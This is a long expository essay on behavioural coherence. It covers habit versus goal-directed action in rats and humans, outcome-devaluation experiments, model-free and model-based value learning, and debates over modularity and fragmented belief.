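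The post adds that the pressure towards coherence grows once some coherent creatures exist, because they can exploit the rest, much as a trader could run a money pump. But coherence may also slow a creature down. A commenter compares a creature that never slips with one that slips on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time over each. If a single slip loses the race, the faster creature wins more often than not over any distance up to 68 steps, since 0.99⁶⁸ is just above one half. Selection would then favour coherence mainly in long sequences of actions, where errors have more time to add up.

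These are thought experiments, and they don't show how strong the pressure has been in any real species. Selection can leave harmful reflexes in place. Reed warblers, for example, feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest. Selection also fits reflexes to the conditions in which a creature's ancestors lived. If the lake warmed or turned cloudy, the animal's two reflexes might start to conflict again. No individual could fix this, so the conflict would last until the species evolved or died out.

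### New means and fixed ends

A single feedback loop can adjust the size of its response but usually can't switch to a different kind of response. If a torpedo's rudder jams, the guidance system will keep sending signals to turn the rudder further, whereas a driver whose steering fails will brake.

Rats can switch to very different movements to reach the same goal. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats learned to swim through a maze to reach food. When Macfarlane put in a raised floor so that they had to wade, they needed just one run to do as well as before. Wading uses different movements and feels different, so the rats can't have learned only a chain of swimming strokes, each triggered by the last.

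Powers could explain some of this by stacking loops. In his theory, a higher loop sets the reference signals of the loops below it rather than commanding movements. When a driver goes home, her higher loops set the sight of a smooth left turn as the reference, then the sight of a straight road, and lower loops do whatever steering is needed that day. In the rats, a higher loop might have kept setting the next corner of the maze as the reference while lower loops for swimming gave way to lower loops for wading. That would explain how the rats used a means they already had. It is less clear how stacked loops would let an animal discover a means that none of its loops had used before, as Teschner's wasp seems to have done with her caterpillar.

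Powers applied his feedback equations to a rat that gets a pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If the rat keeps its intake at r pellets a minute, and the experimenter adds f free pellets a minute, it should press n(r − f) times a minute. With r = 2 and no free food, it presses 20 times a minute if a pellet takes 10 presses and 40 times if a pellet takes 20. It stops when it gets two free pellets a minute. Powers says that both predictions agree with what experimenters have seen. The rat looks purposeful because it works only as much as it needs to, but the loop has no way to decide that two pellets a minute are no longer worth the effort. Most of the rats in the experiments that raised the number of presses per pellet did cut back on food, so something in them must have been weighing one quantity against another, or changing the target intake.

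A thermostat will go on heating a house after the family has moved out, because nothing inside it can change the setting. In a stack of loops, a higher loop can change the setting of a lower one, but there is no higher loop to change the setting of the top one. A driver who hears on the radio that her office has flooded can turn round at the next roundabout. The loop that keeps her in her lane works equally well whether she heads home or drives on to the flooded office.

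## Goal-directed action and habit

An animal, unlike a feedback loop with a fixed setting, can stop pursuing something it no longer wants. Psychologists test whether it does stop using outcome devaluation, a method they developed with rats that pressed a lever for food. Rats have to learn to press levers, so a rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants is probably acting from habit, not reflex.

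### Putting rats off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. In the final test, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

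The second group was needed because sickness might make any rat sluggish, so a comparison with healthy rats would have shown little. All the rats had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the lever had previously produced the food they disliked.

The test had to run without food because a rat that pressed the lever and got a disgusting pellet would learn from the experience and soon stop, even if it had been pressing purely out of habit. Without pellets, every rat presses less as it discovers that the lever no longer delivers food, but that affects both groups alike. The group that now dislikes the food can cut back more than the other only by combining two things it learned at different times: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now disgusting.

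In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the others, so the rats seem to have pressed the lever to get the food. But those that disliked the food still pressed sometimes. Dickinson later recalled that he and Adams had suspected these remaining presses were habitual, but the rats may also have still wanted the food a little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

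### When practice makes a habit

Rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep working for it after extensive training. Dickinson's group first demonstrated this, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it in its account of the animal research. The usual interpretation is that, after enough practice, the sight of the box and lever is enough to trigger pressing.

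But practice doesn't always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats still responded to devaluation after extensive training. The effect depends partly on how the lever delivers food. If every tenth press delivers a pellet, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets three pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times gets six. If instead a pellet becomes available every ten seconds or so and the next press delivers it, both rats get between five and six a minute. Habits form more readily on the second schedule. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on the first schedule and found that pressing stayed goal-directed. If anything, it seemed to become more so with training.

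Dickinson suggested that steady responding contributes to habit as much as repetition does. An animal that presses fast and steadily rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it gradually loses the knowledge that pressing produces the food. This would also explain why rats that can choose between two responses stay goal-directed even after long training, since time spent on one response is a break from the other. Klossek and colleagues found a similar difference in 2011, using video clips as rewards. Participants who had been free to choose between two actions avoided the one that led to a clip they had seen too often, while those who had been offered one action at a time performed both equally often.

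### Stored and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards, offers two ways in which an animal could settle what pressing is worth. One is to keep a single number, V, for pressing the lever in this box, and to adjust it after each press:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Here r is the worth of what the press brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If every press brings food worth 1 and α is 0.1, V rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first press, to 0.19 after the second and to about 0.9 after the twenty-second. V summarises the worth of past rewards without recording what they were.

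The other way is to remember what pressing leads to and work out a value whenever one is needed. The animal multiplies the probability of each outcome by its present worth and adds up the results:

value of pressing = Σ P(outcome | pressing) × present worth of the outcome.

If pressing brings food nine times in ten, food is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the expected value of pressing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

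A rat that has stored a value of 0.9 for pressing a lever and a rat that computes the same value will behave alike as long as nothing changes. If the food's worth falls from 1 to 0, the computed value becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 before the rat presses the lever again. The stored value stays at 0.9 because only a press can change it. One unrewarded press lowers it to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.81, and after seven it is still 0.43.

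The stored value falls at the same rate in a rat that dislikes only the free food, because this rat gets no pellets in the test either. Two groups that relied entirely on stored values would therefore press equally often. Adams and Dickinson's groups did not, which suggests that their rats were computing values at least some of the time.

Computer scientists call the first method model-free and the second model-based, because only the second needs a model of which actions lead to which results. The model-based method adjusts faster but takes more computation. A driver who faces five junctions with three exits each has 3⁵ = 243 routes to consider. If she has a stored value for each exit, she only needs to compare three numbers at each junction.

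Stored values can make behaviour fairly coherent even if the animal never considers the results of its actions. If pressing one lever has a stored value of 0.9, a second 0.6 and a third 0.3, a rat that always picks the highest will never make circular choices, and it could do well on a revealed preference test. But each value applies to one action in one setting. Actions that earn the same food can have a high value in one place and a low value in another, and the rule for updating the values does not reconcile the two.

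### How control might pass from one to the other

According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the most influential account of how habits take over is that an animal at first acts on what it knows about the results of its actions. Meanwhile, a direct link from situation to response strengthens until it influences behaviour more than that knowledge does. This account describes the change but doesn't explain why it would benefit the animal.

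Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain estimates how uncertain each kind of value is and acts on the more certain one. Early in training, the computed value is more certain. After three rewarded presses at a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value is only 0.27 when the food is worth 1, but a rat that has noticed that the lever produces food can already compute a value close to 1. The stored value becomes accurate with practice, but computing a value always means working through a chain of possible events, which introduces errors and shortcuts however much practice the animal has had. The stored value therefore eventually becomes more reliable.

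This fits some of the evidence. Stored values should take longer to become reliable when there are more actions and outcomes to learn about, which could be another reason rats with a choice of responses stay goal-directed. Rebar describes a 2017 paper in which people with an incentive to do well tended to abandon their habits and deliberate, and then did worse than those who stuck to them. But relying on the more certain value works badly just after a change. The well-trained rat's stored value seems reliable because it is based on hundreds of presses, all from before the food made the rat sick.

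It is less clear that human habits are stored values of this kind. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that used a separate decision task to estimate how much people relied on each method. People who relied more on computed values adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on stored values made no difference. More surprisingly, an exploratory analysis in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found that learning by stored values was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while learning by computed values was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. Perhaps human habits depend on how often someone has repeated an action, regardless of the reward that followed.

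### Five attempts to create habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that training could turn an action into a habit in people too. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

No other experiment had shown this effect when de Wit and colleagues began looking for it. They ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and the last two repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible.

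| Participants | What they worked for | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding mild electric shocks | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Coins that could win cinema vouchers | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
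| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

To devalue an outcome, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, took out one earpiece, announced a stock market crash in which some coins began to subtract points, or let people eat as much of one snack as they wanted. Then they tested whether people kept responding. They gave no feedback during this test, for the same reason as in the experiments with rats.

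People adjusted well, however much they had practised. In the shock experiment, they responded 74% less often to the signal for the disconnected wrist, but only 2% less often to the other signal. In the noise experiment there was a hint that training mattered, but the people with the most training were as flexible as those with the least. If training had produced habits in the snack experiments, the change in pressing should have differed less between the two snacks after more training. In New York, the difference was 0.66 presses a second after one day of training and 0.84 after three. In Amsterdam, the differences were 1.41 and 1.39.

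Where training differed between groups, each group had only 24 to 38 people, but that should have given about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's. De Wit and colleagues concluded that no existing procedure could reliably create habits in healthy people through repetition. Other researchers have since failed to detect habit formation in people with a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

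There are several possible reasons for the failures:

- Three days may be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Rebar mentions a later one with a range from 4 to 335.
- Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing.
- In both repetitions, the experimenters told people at the start of every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more food. Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.
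- People may have formed habits but overridden them.

*A novel free-operant framework* supports the first of these. It describes a phone game that did produce habits, as measured by the devaluation test, in people who trained for longer. The people most engaged in the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more.

The last possibility is harder to check, because someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. In an earlier study with the shock task, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder did as well as other people after brief training but kept avoiding the harmless shock after longer training. De Wit and colleagues suggest that everyone may have formed the same habit, but only the patients were unable to suppress it. Brain scans suggest that there are two separate processes, since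 people with stronger connections between one pair of brain areas did better at a devaluation test, while people with stronger connections between another pair did worse.

### Too little time to think

If people override their habits, the habits should show when there is no time to override them. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues taught people which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for only about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols and let everyone learn the new arrangement.

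When they worked at their own pace, the people with long practice coped with the new arrangement as well as the old. But the experimenters also made them respond on the last of four beeps, spaced 400 milliseconds apart, and varied how long before that beep the symbol appeared. With little time, people who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than the others did. They were most likely to make this mistake 300 to 600 milliseconds after seeing the symbol. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) reports that the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds. Hardwick and colleagues infer that the practised response is ready first and the goal-directed one replaces it a moment later. A habit may therefore be active without being visible, even when someone's behaviour is entirely goal-directed.

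Swapping the keys changed how to get the right answer but not how much it was worth, so this was not a devaluation test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, people made more habitual responses in the key-swapping task than in a devaluation task. With more time, habitual responses became rarer in the first task and more common in the second. That rise may be because people with only a fifth of a second to respond sometimes fail to press at all, which a devaluation test can mistake for a decision not to pursue the devalued outcome. So far, time pressure has been much better at revealing habits when the correct action changes than when the outcome loses value. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, regard it as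 an open question how the two kinds of control interact when people have to act fast.

### Habit and intention in a normal week

Habits are hard to create in the laboratory, yet in the diary study by Rebar and colleagues, people attributed most of their actions to habit and also said they intended most of them. A University of Surrey press release, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), reports that 46% of actions were both habitual and intended. The other figures in the table follow from the study's totals by subtraction.

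| | Intended | Not intended | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not triggered by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| All | 76% | 24% | 100% |

The university takes the overlap as a sign that people form habits that support their goals, and Rebar also thinks habits and goals are often aligned. That is probably true, since people would seldom repeat something that never did them any good. But the 46% is weak evidence for it. Habit triggered 65% of actions and people intended 76%, so if the two were unrelated, about 49% of actions would still be both habitual and intended. People intended a smaller share of the actions that habit triggered (71%) than of the others (86%).

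About one action in five was therefore triggered by habit and not intended. Not all of these actions worked against the person's goals, since someone who glances at her phone without meaning to may lose nothing by it. Some probably did, such as evening snacking by people trying to lose weight, which Rebar gives as an example of a bad habit.

The diary study also used a looser notion of habit than the devaluation experiments. It asked people how far they had started an action without conscious thought, but an action started that way can still have a purpose. Butterfill gives the example of seeing that the last bus is about to leave and breaking into a run. The runner may not know whether he hopes to reach the door in time or to make the driver notice him and wait. He would presumably stop if someone told him that another bus was coming, so the running is purposeful. In the diary study, he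 might well have recorded it as automatic. The 65% may therefore be too high as an estimate of habit in the strict sense, even if people also overlook some of their habits.

### Do habits serve goals?

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that habits are driven by goals. They see a habit as a way of reaching a goal that a person has used so often she no longer has to think about it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) disagreed. They reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do something familiar instead of what they meant to do, and concluded that situations trigger habitual responses regardless of a person's goals. They accept that a habit can operate alongside a goal and help a person achieve it, and they attribute much of the disagreement to the assumption that behaviour must be either wholly goal-directed or wholly independent of goals.

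Some of de Wit and colleagues' results support Kruglanski and Szumowska's view. In the snack experiments, many people kept pressing to some extent for a food they had just eaten their fill of, which looks like habit. In Amsterdam, the experimenters then asked everyone which snack they still wanted and told them to press only for that one, with less than a second to respond each time. Out of 27 chances, people pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Most of the earlier pressing was therefore probably within their control. They may have thought the experimenters wanted them to continue, or may have had nothing better to do, and either would be a goal of sorts.

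De Wit and colleagues, however, describe a field experiment that suggests the opposite. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more than people with a weaker habit, even when the popcorn was stale. In a meeting room, strength of habit made no difference. The goal of eating something nice does not easily explain why habit affected how much stale popcorn people ate in one room but not the other, but the result makes sense if the cinema triggers the eating.

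A defender of the goal view could answer that people eat popcorn at the cinema because it is part of the proper night out they want. But if any persistent action can count as serving some further goal, nothing could show that a habit runs without one. Wood and colleagues make this objection, quoting the psychologist Jan De Houwer's phrase "irrefutable claim". The same problem arises when an observer invents a goal to fit whatever a mouse or a driver has done.

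Slips are also consistent with both views. Someone who presses the old key in Hardwick's experiment wants to get the answer right and is using a method that used to work, so a defender of the goal-directed view can say that only the method was out of date. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need a case where a familiar setting prompts an action in someone who no longer has any of the goals it served and has not simply resolved to keep going. A fair test would require them to name those goals in advance and remove them all. In a cinema, they might offer free, stale popcorn to people who have just had a large dinner and are watching alone, which would remove hunger, taste, company and getting their money's worth as reasons to eat. If people with the habit still ate more than they would in a meeting room, it would be hard to name a goal that explained the difference.

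## Specialised modules and divided minds

People who eat stale popcorn in a cinema usually know that it is stale. Habit is one explanation of why this knowledge makes so little difference. Another is that the mechanism that controls the eating cannot use it. If the mind contains many such mechanisms, it is harder to see how a person's behaviour could be coherent.

### Fodor's marks of a module

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strict sense and listed nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them roughly as follows.

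| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles one kind of subject matter, such as faces or sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to, so English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps that led to it |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less |
| Encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere in the mind |
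| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple, such as "dog" or "chair" but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuits in the brain |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can knock it out and leave the rest intact, as in people who can no longer recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures on its own schedule, as when children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24 |

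A system counts as a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of these marks to a fair degree. Encapsulation matters most, partly because it helps explain some of the others. A mechanism with less information to search works faster, and one that has no access to a person's wishes will run regardless of them.

*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2022) illustrates encapsulation with a drawing by Roger Shepard in which a large monster seems to chase a small one down a corridor, though both are the same size on the page. The visual system judges an object's size from the angle it fills at the eye and how far away it seems to be. If two objects fill the same angle and one is twice as far away, it must be twice as tall. The lines of the corridor make one monster seem further away, so it looks bigger. A viewer can measure both monsters and understand how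 the illusion works, and still see one as bigger than the other.

Fodor thought this isolation was useful, because a creature that saw whatever it expected or wanted to see would not survive for long. But perception is probably not completely closed. If a cough hides the first sound of a word, people hear "-eel" as "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and as "peel" in one about an orange. Experience can also shape perception slowly. Adults in some hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari hardly see the Müller-Lyer illusion. This seems to depend on what people grow up with, and reading about the illusion does not remove it.

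Other apparent effects of belief on perception have turned out to be effects on judgement. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The difference disappeared when researchers told participants to report only how far away the target looked.

Encapsulated perception does little harm to coherent conduct as long as something can overrule it, as when someone trusts a ruler over her eyes.

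### Why reasoning seemed different

Fodor argued that whatever does the overruling can't be a module. Suppose the driver wonders whether the bridge will reopen by Monday. The weather forecast may be relevant, and so may a rumour of a strike or how long the last repair took. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. Fodor therefore called belief formation "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows could in principle be relevant to anything else.

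He also called it "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the person's whole set of beliefs. The idea that the council is lying about the bridge might fit every notice the driver has read. But to accept it she would have to change her mind about many other things, such as why workmen have dug up the road.

An encapsulated mechanism has access to only limited information, so it could not form beliefs in this way. Fodor concluded that reasoning is not modular. He thought this was bad news for psychology because, in his view, the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

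Fodor's argument is about the information a good reasoner would need to be able to use, and people may fall well short of that. The driver, for example, may know about the strike and never connect it with the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Fodor needs only the weaker claim that reasoning draws on a fairly wide range of information, which is hard to deny.

### The case for modules throughout

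Many evolutionary psychologists think that reasoning and planning are modular too, a view called massive modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms. They reasoned that such mechanisms would have solved our ancestors' recurring problems, such as finding food and mates, faster and more reliably than general ones. Critics reply that a few general mechanisms with a library of specialised programs might have done just as well.

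Another argument for massive modularity is that thinking would otherwise take too long. To check 1,000 beliefs for contradictions two at a time, a mind would need 499,500 comparisons. Some contradictions appear only when three beliefs are put together, and there are about 166 million sets of three. No brain could check all of these whenever it learned something new. Defenders infer that each mechanism must be cut off from most of what the person knows. But a mechanism can have access to all of that knowledge without searching through all of it. *Modularity in cognition* gives the example of an internet search engine, which does one specialised job but can draw on the whole internet.

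This example fits Barrett and Kurzban's view because they don't require modules to be encapsulated. They compare modules to enzymes, which float in a shared fluid and react only with molecules that fit them. Modules might likewise share a pool of information, each responding only to what it can process. This would answer Fodor's objection that a wholly modular mind would still need a general-purpose mechanism to send each piece of information to the right module.

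The best-known evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a card puzzle. Suppose each card shows an employee's years of service on one side and whether he gets a pension on the other. The rule is that anyone who has worked for 15 years gets a pension. To check whether anyone has broken it, one should turn over the cards that say "15 years" and "no pension". Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that people who imagined being workers tended to look for employers who withheld pensions they owed. Those who imagined being employers tended to look for workers drawing pensions they had not earned, which the rule doesn't forbid.

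Cosmides and others take results like these as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But a separate mechanism should sometimes fail on its own, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble with this kind of reasoning also have other social difficulties.

A 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues suggests that something like encapsulation exists outside perception. They offered participants fudge in the shape of faeces. The participants knew that it was fudge, but were more reluctant to eat it than those who got the same fudge in another shape. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich objected that the participants would have eaten it for a small sum of money. Barrett and Kurzban reply that people normally pay for fudge, so if an experimenter has to pay them to eat it, their knowledge hasn't switched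 off their disgust. Both points seem right. Knowing that it is fudge may have no effect on the disgust, but people can still weigh the disgust against the money when they decide whether to eat it.

### Contradictions that nothing reconciles

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis argued that people often hold contradictory information and that the mind need not resolve the contradictions. If one module has no access to the information in another, the two can contradict each other for years while both work properly. Reconciling them would require another mechanism, which natural selection would have produced only if the contradictions had harmed survival or reproduction. Kurzban and Aktipis therefore think psychologists should not assume that consistency is normal and that only inconsistency needs explaining.

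Other people do notice contradictions, however, and may trust someone less because of them. Kurzban and Aktipis proposed that people have a set of mechanisms, which they called the social cognitive interface, for influencing what others think of their character, abilities and prospects. The claims it produces have to be plausible, because a boast nobody believes is useless, but they don't have to be accurate or match the information that guides the rest of the person's behaviour.

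Suppose the driver sincerely tells her manager that she will finish a report by Friday, but that evening she books a babysitter for Saturday so that she can work on the report. On the modular view, she has one estimate that she uses for talking to her manager and another for planning her weekend. Neither is more truly her opinion than the other. On this view she is not deceiving herself, because no single self is both deceiver and deceived.

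This explanation differs from the idea that she is simply an optimist, because an optimist wouldn't have booked the babysitter. It also suggests that what she tells her manager should become more accurate if he can easily check it, while her plans for the weekend should be fairly accurate all along.

Some findings about consistency fit this account better than others. Coppock and Green's experiment suggested that elites' opinions may line up partly because other people criticise inconsistency, as one would expect if consistency were largely a matter of keeping up appearances. But most of the students who divided money with an anonymous stranger made choices that fitted a single ranking, even though they had little reputation to protect. Something other than a concern for appearances probably kept their choices consistent.

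Barrett and Kurzban wrote in 2006, a year before Kurzban's paper with Aktipis, that mechanisms for judgement and decision probably need to reconcile contradictory information before a person acts. The two positions are compatible if contradictions last only where they do little harm. The driver's two estimates cause no trouble on Wednesday, but she can't act on both when her manager asks for the report on Friday afternoon.

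### From two beliefs to one plan

Kurzban developed these ideas in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011), in which he compares part of the mind to a press secretary. Fodor reviewed it in the London Review of Books and argued that separate modules would explain too much.

If one of the driver's modules contains the information that the bridge is open and another that it is shut, she can go on contradicting herself because no module contains both. But suppose one module contains the information that the bridge is shut and another that her dentist is on the far side of the river. She needs to combine these beliefs to see that she should leave early, and the same separation between modules that lets her contradict herself would stop her from combining them.

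Fodor argues that people often succeed in what they do because their behaviour is coherent, and that it is coherent because they draw rational inferences. To draw these inferences, he thinks, they need something that can combine beliefs on any subject, which he calls an executive. He accepts that people sometimes reason badly, but thinks they reason quite reliably when a lot is at stake.

Fodor also rejects Kurzban's claim that modules make it easier to explain why preferences depend on context. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. Kurzban suggests that different modules switch on and off in different contexts. Fodor replies that this exchanges a long list of preferences for an equally long list of modules. With ten drinks, four times of day and five kinds of company, either list has to cover 200 combinations. A mind that can build the thought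 of coffee in the morning from its thoughts of coffee and of morning needs only 19 such thoughts and a way to combine them.

Successful behaviour doesn't always depend on inference. Natural selection made the lake animal's two reflexes work together, although nothing in the animal compared them. But selection can coordinate responses only to situations that recur over many generations, so it can't have prepared anyone for this bridge and this dentist. Fodor's argument is strongest for successful behaviour in new situations, which are very common in human life.

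It is less clear that the driver needs an executive. If modules share a pool of information, as Barrett and Kurzban suggest, a mechanism for planning journeys could get both facts from it. But it could then also get the information that the bridge is open, and Kurzban would need another explanation for why the contradiction persists. If modules share more information, it is easier to explain how people make sensible plans but harder to explain how they go on contradicting themselves.

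### A planner made of modules

Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, tries to show how planning could work in a mind made almost entirely of modules. He begins with a very simple planning module, which some animals might have:

1. It takes the animal's strongest desire at the moment, for some result P.
2. It searches for a belief that doing Q would bring about P.
3. It checks whether the animal knows how to do Q and can do it here and now. If so, the animal does Q.
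4. If not, it searches for something else, R, that would bring about Q. After a fixed number of steps it gives up and moves on to the next strongest desire.

Beliefs about any subject can enter this module, but it can do very little with them and can't even join two with "and". If the driver could plan only with this module, she would want her tooth fixed, find that crossing the bridge leads to the dentist, and drive straight to the barrier.

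Carruthers therefore adds mental rehearsal. Before she sets off, the planning module sends the thought of driving to the bridge back to the modules that form beliefs, which process it much as they would something she saw. One of them predicts a barrier. She dislikes the thought of being stuck there, so the plan becomes less attractive and the planning module looks for another. This way she takes the closure into account even though her planning module can't combine beliefs.

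Chimpanzees may do something similar. Carruthers describes a low-ranking chimpanzee who knows where some food is hidden and expects a dominant one to follow her and take it. She digs in the wrong place until he pushes her aside, then doubles back and eats the food. Researchers disagree about whether she means to give him a false belief, but Carruthers thinks she must at least have predicted what he would do. She might have learned the trick from earlier encounters, which would take less foresight.

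Human planning is far more flexible, and Carruthers thinks language explains much of the difference. A sentence can combine information from several modules, and a person can send the combination back to those modules by talking silently to herself.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, which he cites, seemed to support this. They hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, disoriented people, and asked them to find it. Diagonally opposite corners have the same shape, so people had to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. They could normally do this, but not while repeating recorded speech. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found in 2008 that people could use the wall even while repeating speech if they knew beforehand what the task was, or if the room was larger. So language may help people combine information, but they seem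 to have other ways of doing it.

Carruthers's account also suggests how people come to act against their own judgement. The driver's conclusion that it would be best to save her £400 is only a belief. Carruthers supposes that an innate desire to do what one judges best normally turns such beliefs into action. If that desire is weaker than her wish for a weekend away, she books the weekend. Davidson said that her judgement and her wish belonged to partly independent structures in her mind, and Carruthers describes how she could act on the wish instead of the judgement.

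Carruthers calls this the "merest sketch", and it relies on the assumption, which he defends elsewhere, that modules can produce human thinking about matters of fact. It is also fairly close to Fodor's position. Desires of every kind compete in the planning module, any belief can enter it, and language joins beliefs on different subjects. Together, the planning module and language do much of what Fodor wanted an executive to do. If they can work as Carruthers describes, modules can produce coherent behaviour, but only because so much information passes between them.

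### Who or what lacks the information

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the two sides have been talking past each other for decades. They distinguish three levels at which we can describe a mind. At the intentional level, it is a person who sees, wants and decides; at the functional level, a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs; and at the implementational level, cells and chemicals. Similarly, we can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for the taste, and leaving the taste out of a drawing of the molecule doesn't make the drawing incomplete.

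They read Fodor as working at the intentional level. His modules can't use what "you" know, so his definition presupposes a central "you" that they are cut off from. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there are only mechanisms. Every mechanism accepts some inputs and not others, and there is no place where all the information comes together. At this level, saying that the mind consists of modules means little more than saying that it consists of evolved mechanisms and their by-products.

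According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity also claim that each module deals with a particular kind of subject matter, and that some of their opponents deny this. If he is right, the debate involves a real disagreement as well as a confusion.

We can also ask about coherence at the functional level, without supposing that there is a central self. For example, we can ask whether the information that something is fudge reaches the mechanism that produces disgust, and test this by changing what people know and seeing whether they are less disgusted. Barrett and Kurzban themselves say that a mechanism can be encapsulated from some kinds of information and not from others.

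The distinction between levels is a stronger objection to another idea, which Fodor attributes to Kurzban, that strictly speaking modules believe things and people don't. That would be the same mistake as denying that the driver wants a house because none of her brain circuits wants one.

### Beliefs in fragments

People may also keep contradictory beliefs apart without any fixed barrier between them. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis, who lived in Princeton, wrote that he used to think the town's Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

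Lewis explained that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he had not noticed that they conflicted. Once he put them together, he decided instead that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

Philosophers call this view fragmentation. It can also explain why someone can use a piece of knowledge for one task but not for another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of a person who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt". If someone asks her whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", she says yes at once. She knew how to spell the word all along but couldn't use that knowledge to come up with it. Elga and Rayo suggest describing what a person knows with a table that lists the information available to her for each purpose. The driver's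 table might list the news about the bridge as available when a colleague asks which roads are shut, but not when she is choosing a lane on her way to work.

A reminder can usually fix this kind of failure. When a passenger mentions the bridge, the driver changes lanes. But telling someone again that the fudge is only fudge will probably leave her as disgusted as before. Whether a reminder works is a rough way to tell a fragmented belief from an encapsulated mechanism.

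A good reason to expect beliefs to be fragmented is that small groups of beliefs are quicker to check for contradictions. A person with 1,000 beliefs would have to check about 166 million sets of three. If her beliefs fall into 20 separate groups of 50, each group contains only 19,600 such sets, or 392,000 in total, so checking within groups is more than 400 times quicker. She will miss any contradiction between beliefs in different groups, but this seldom matters if each group contains the beliefs she needs for one kind of situation.

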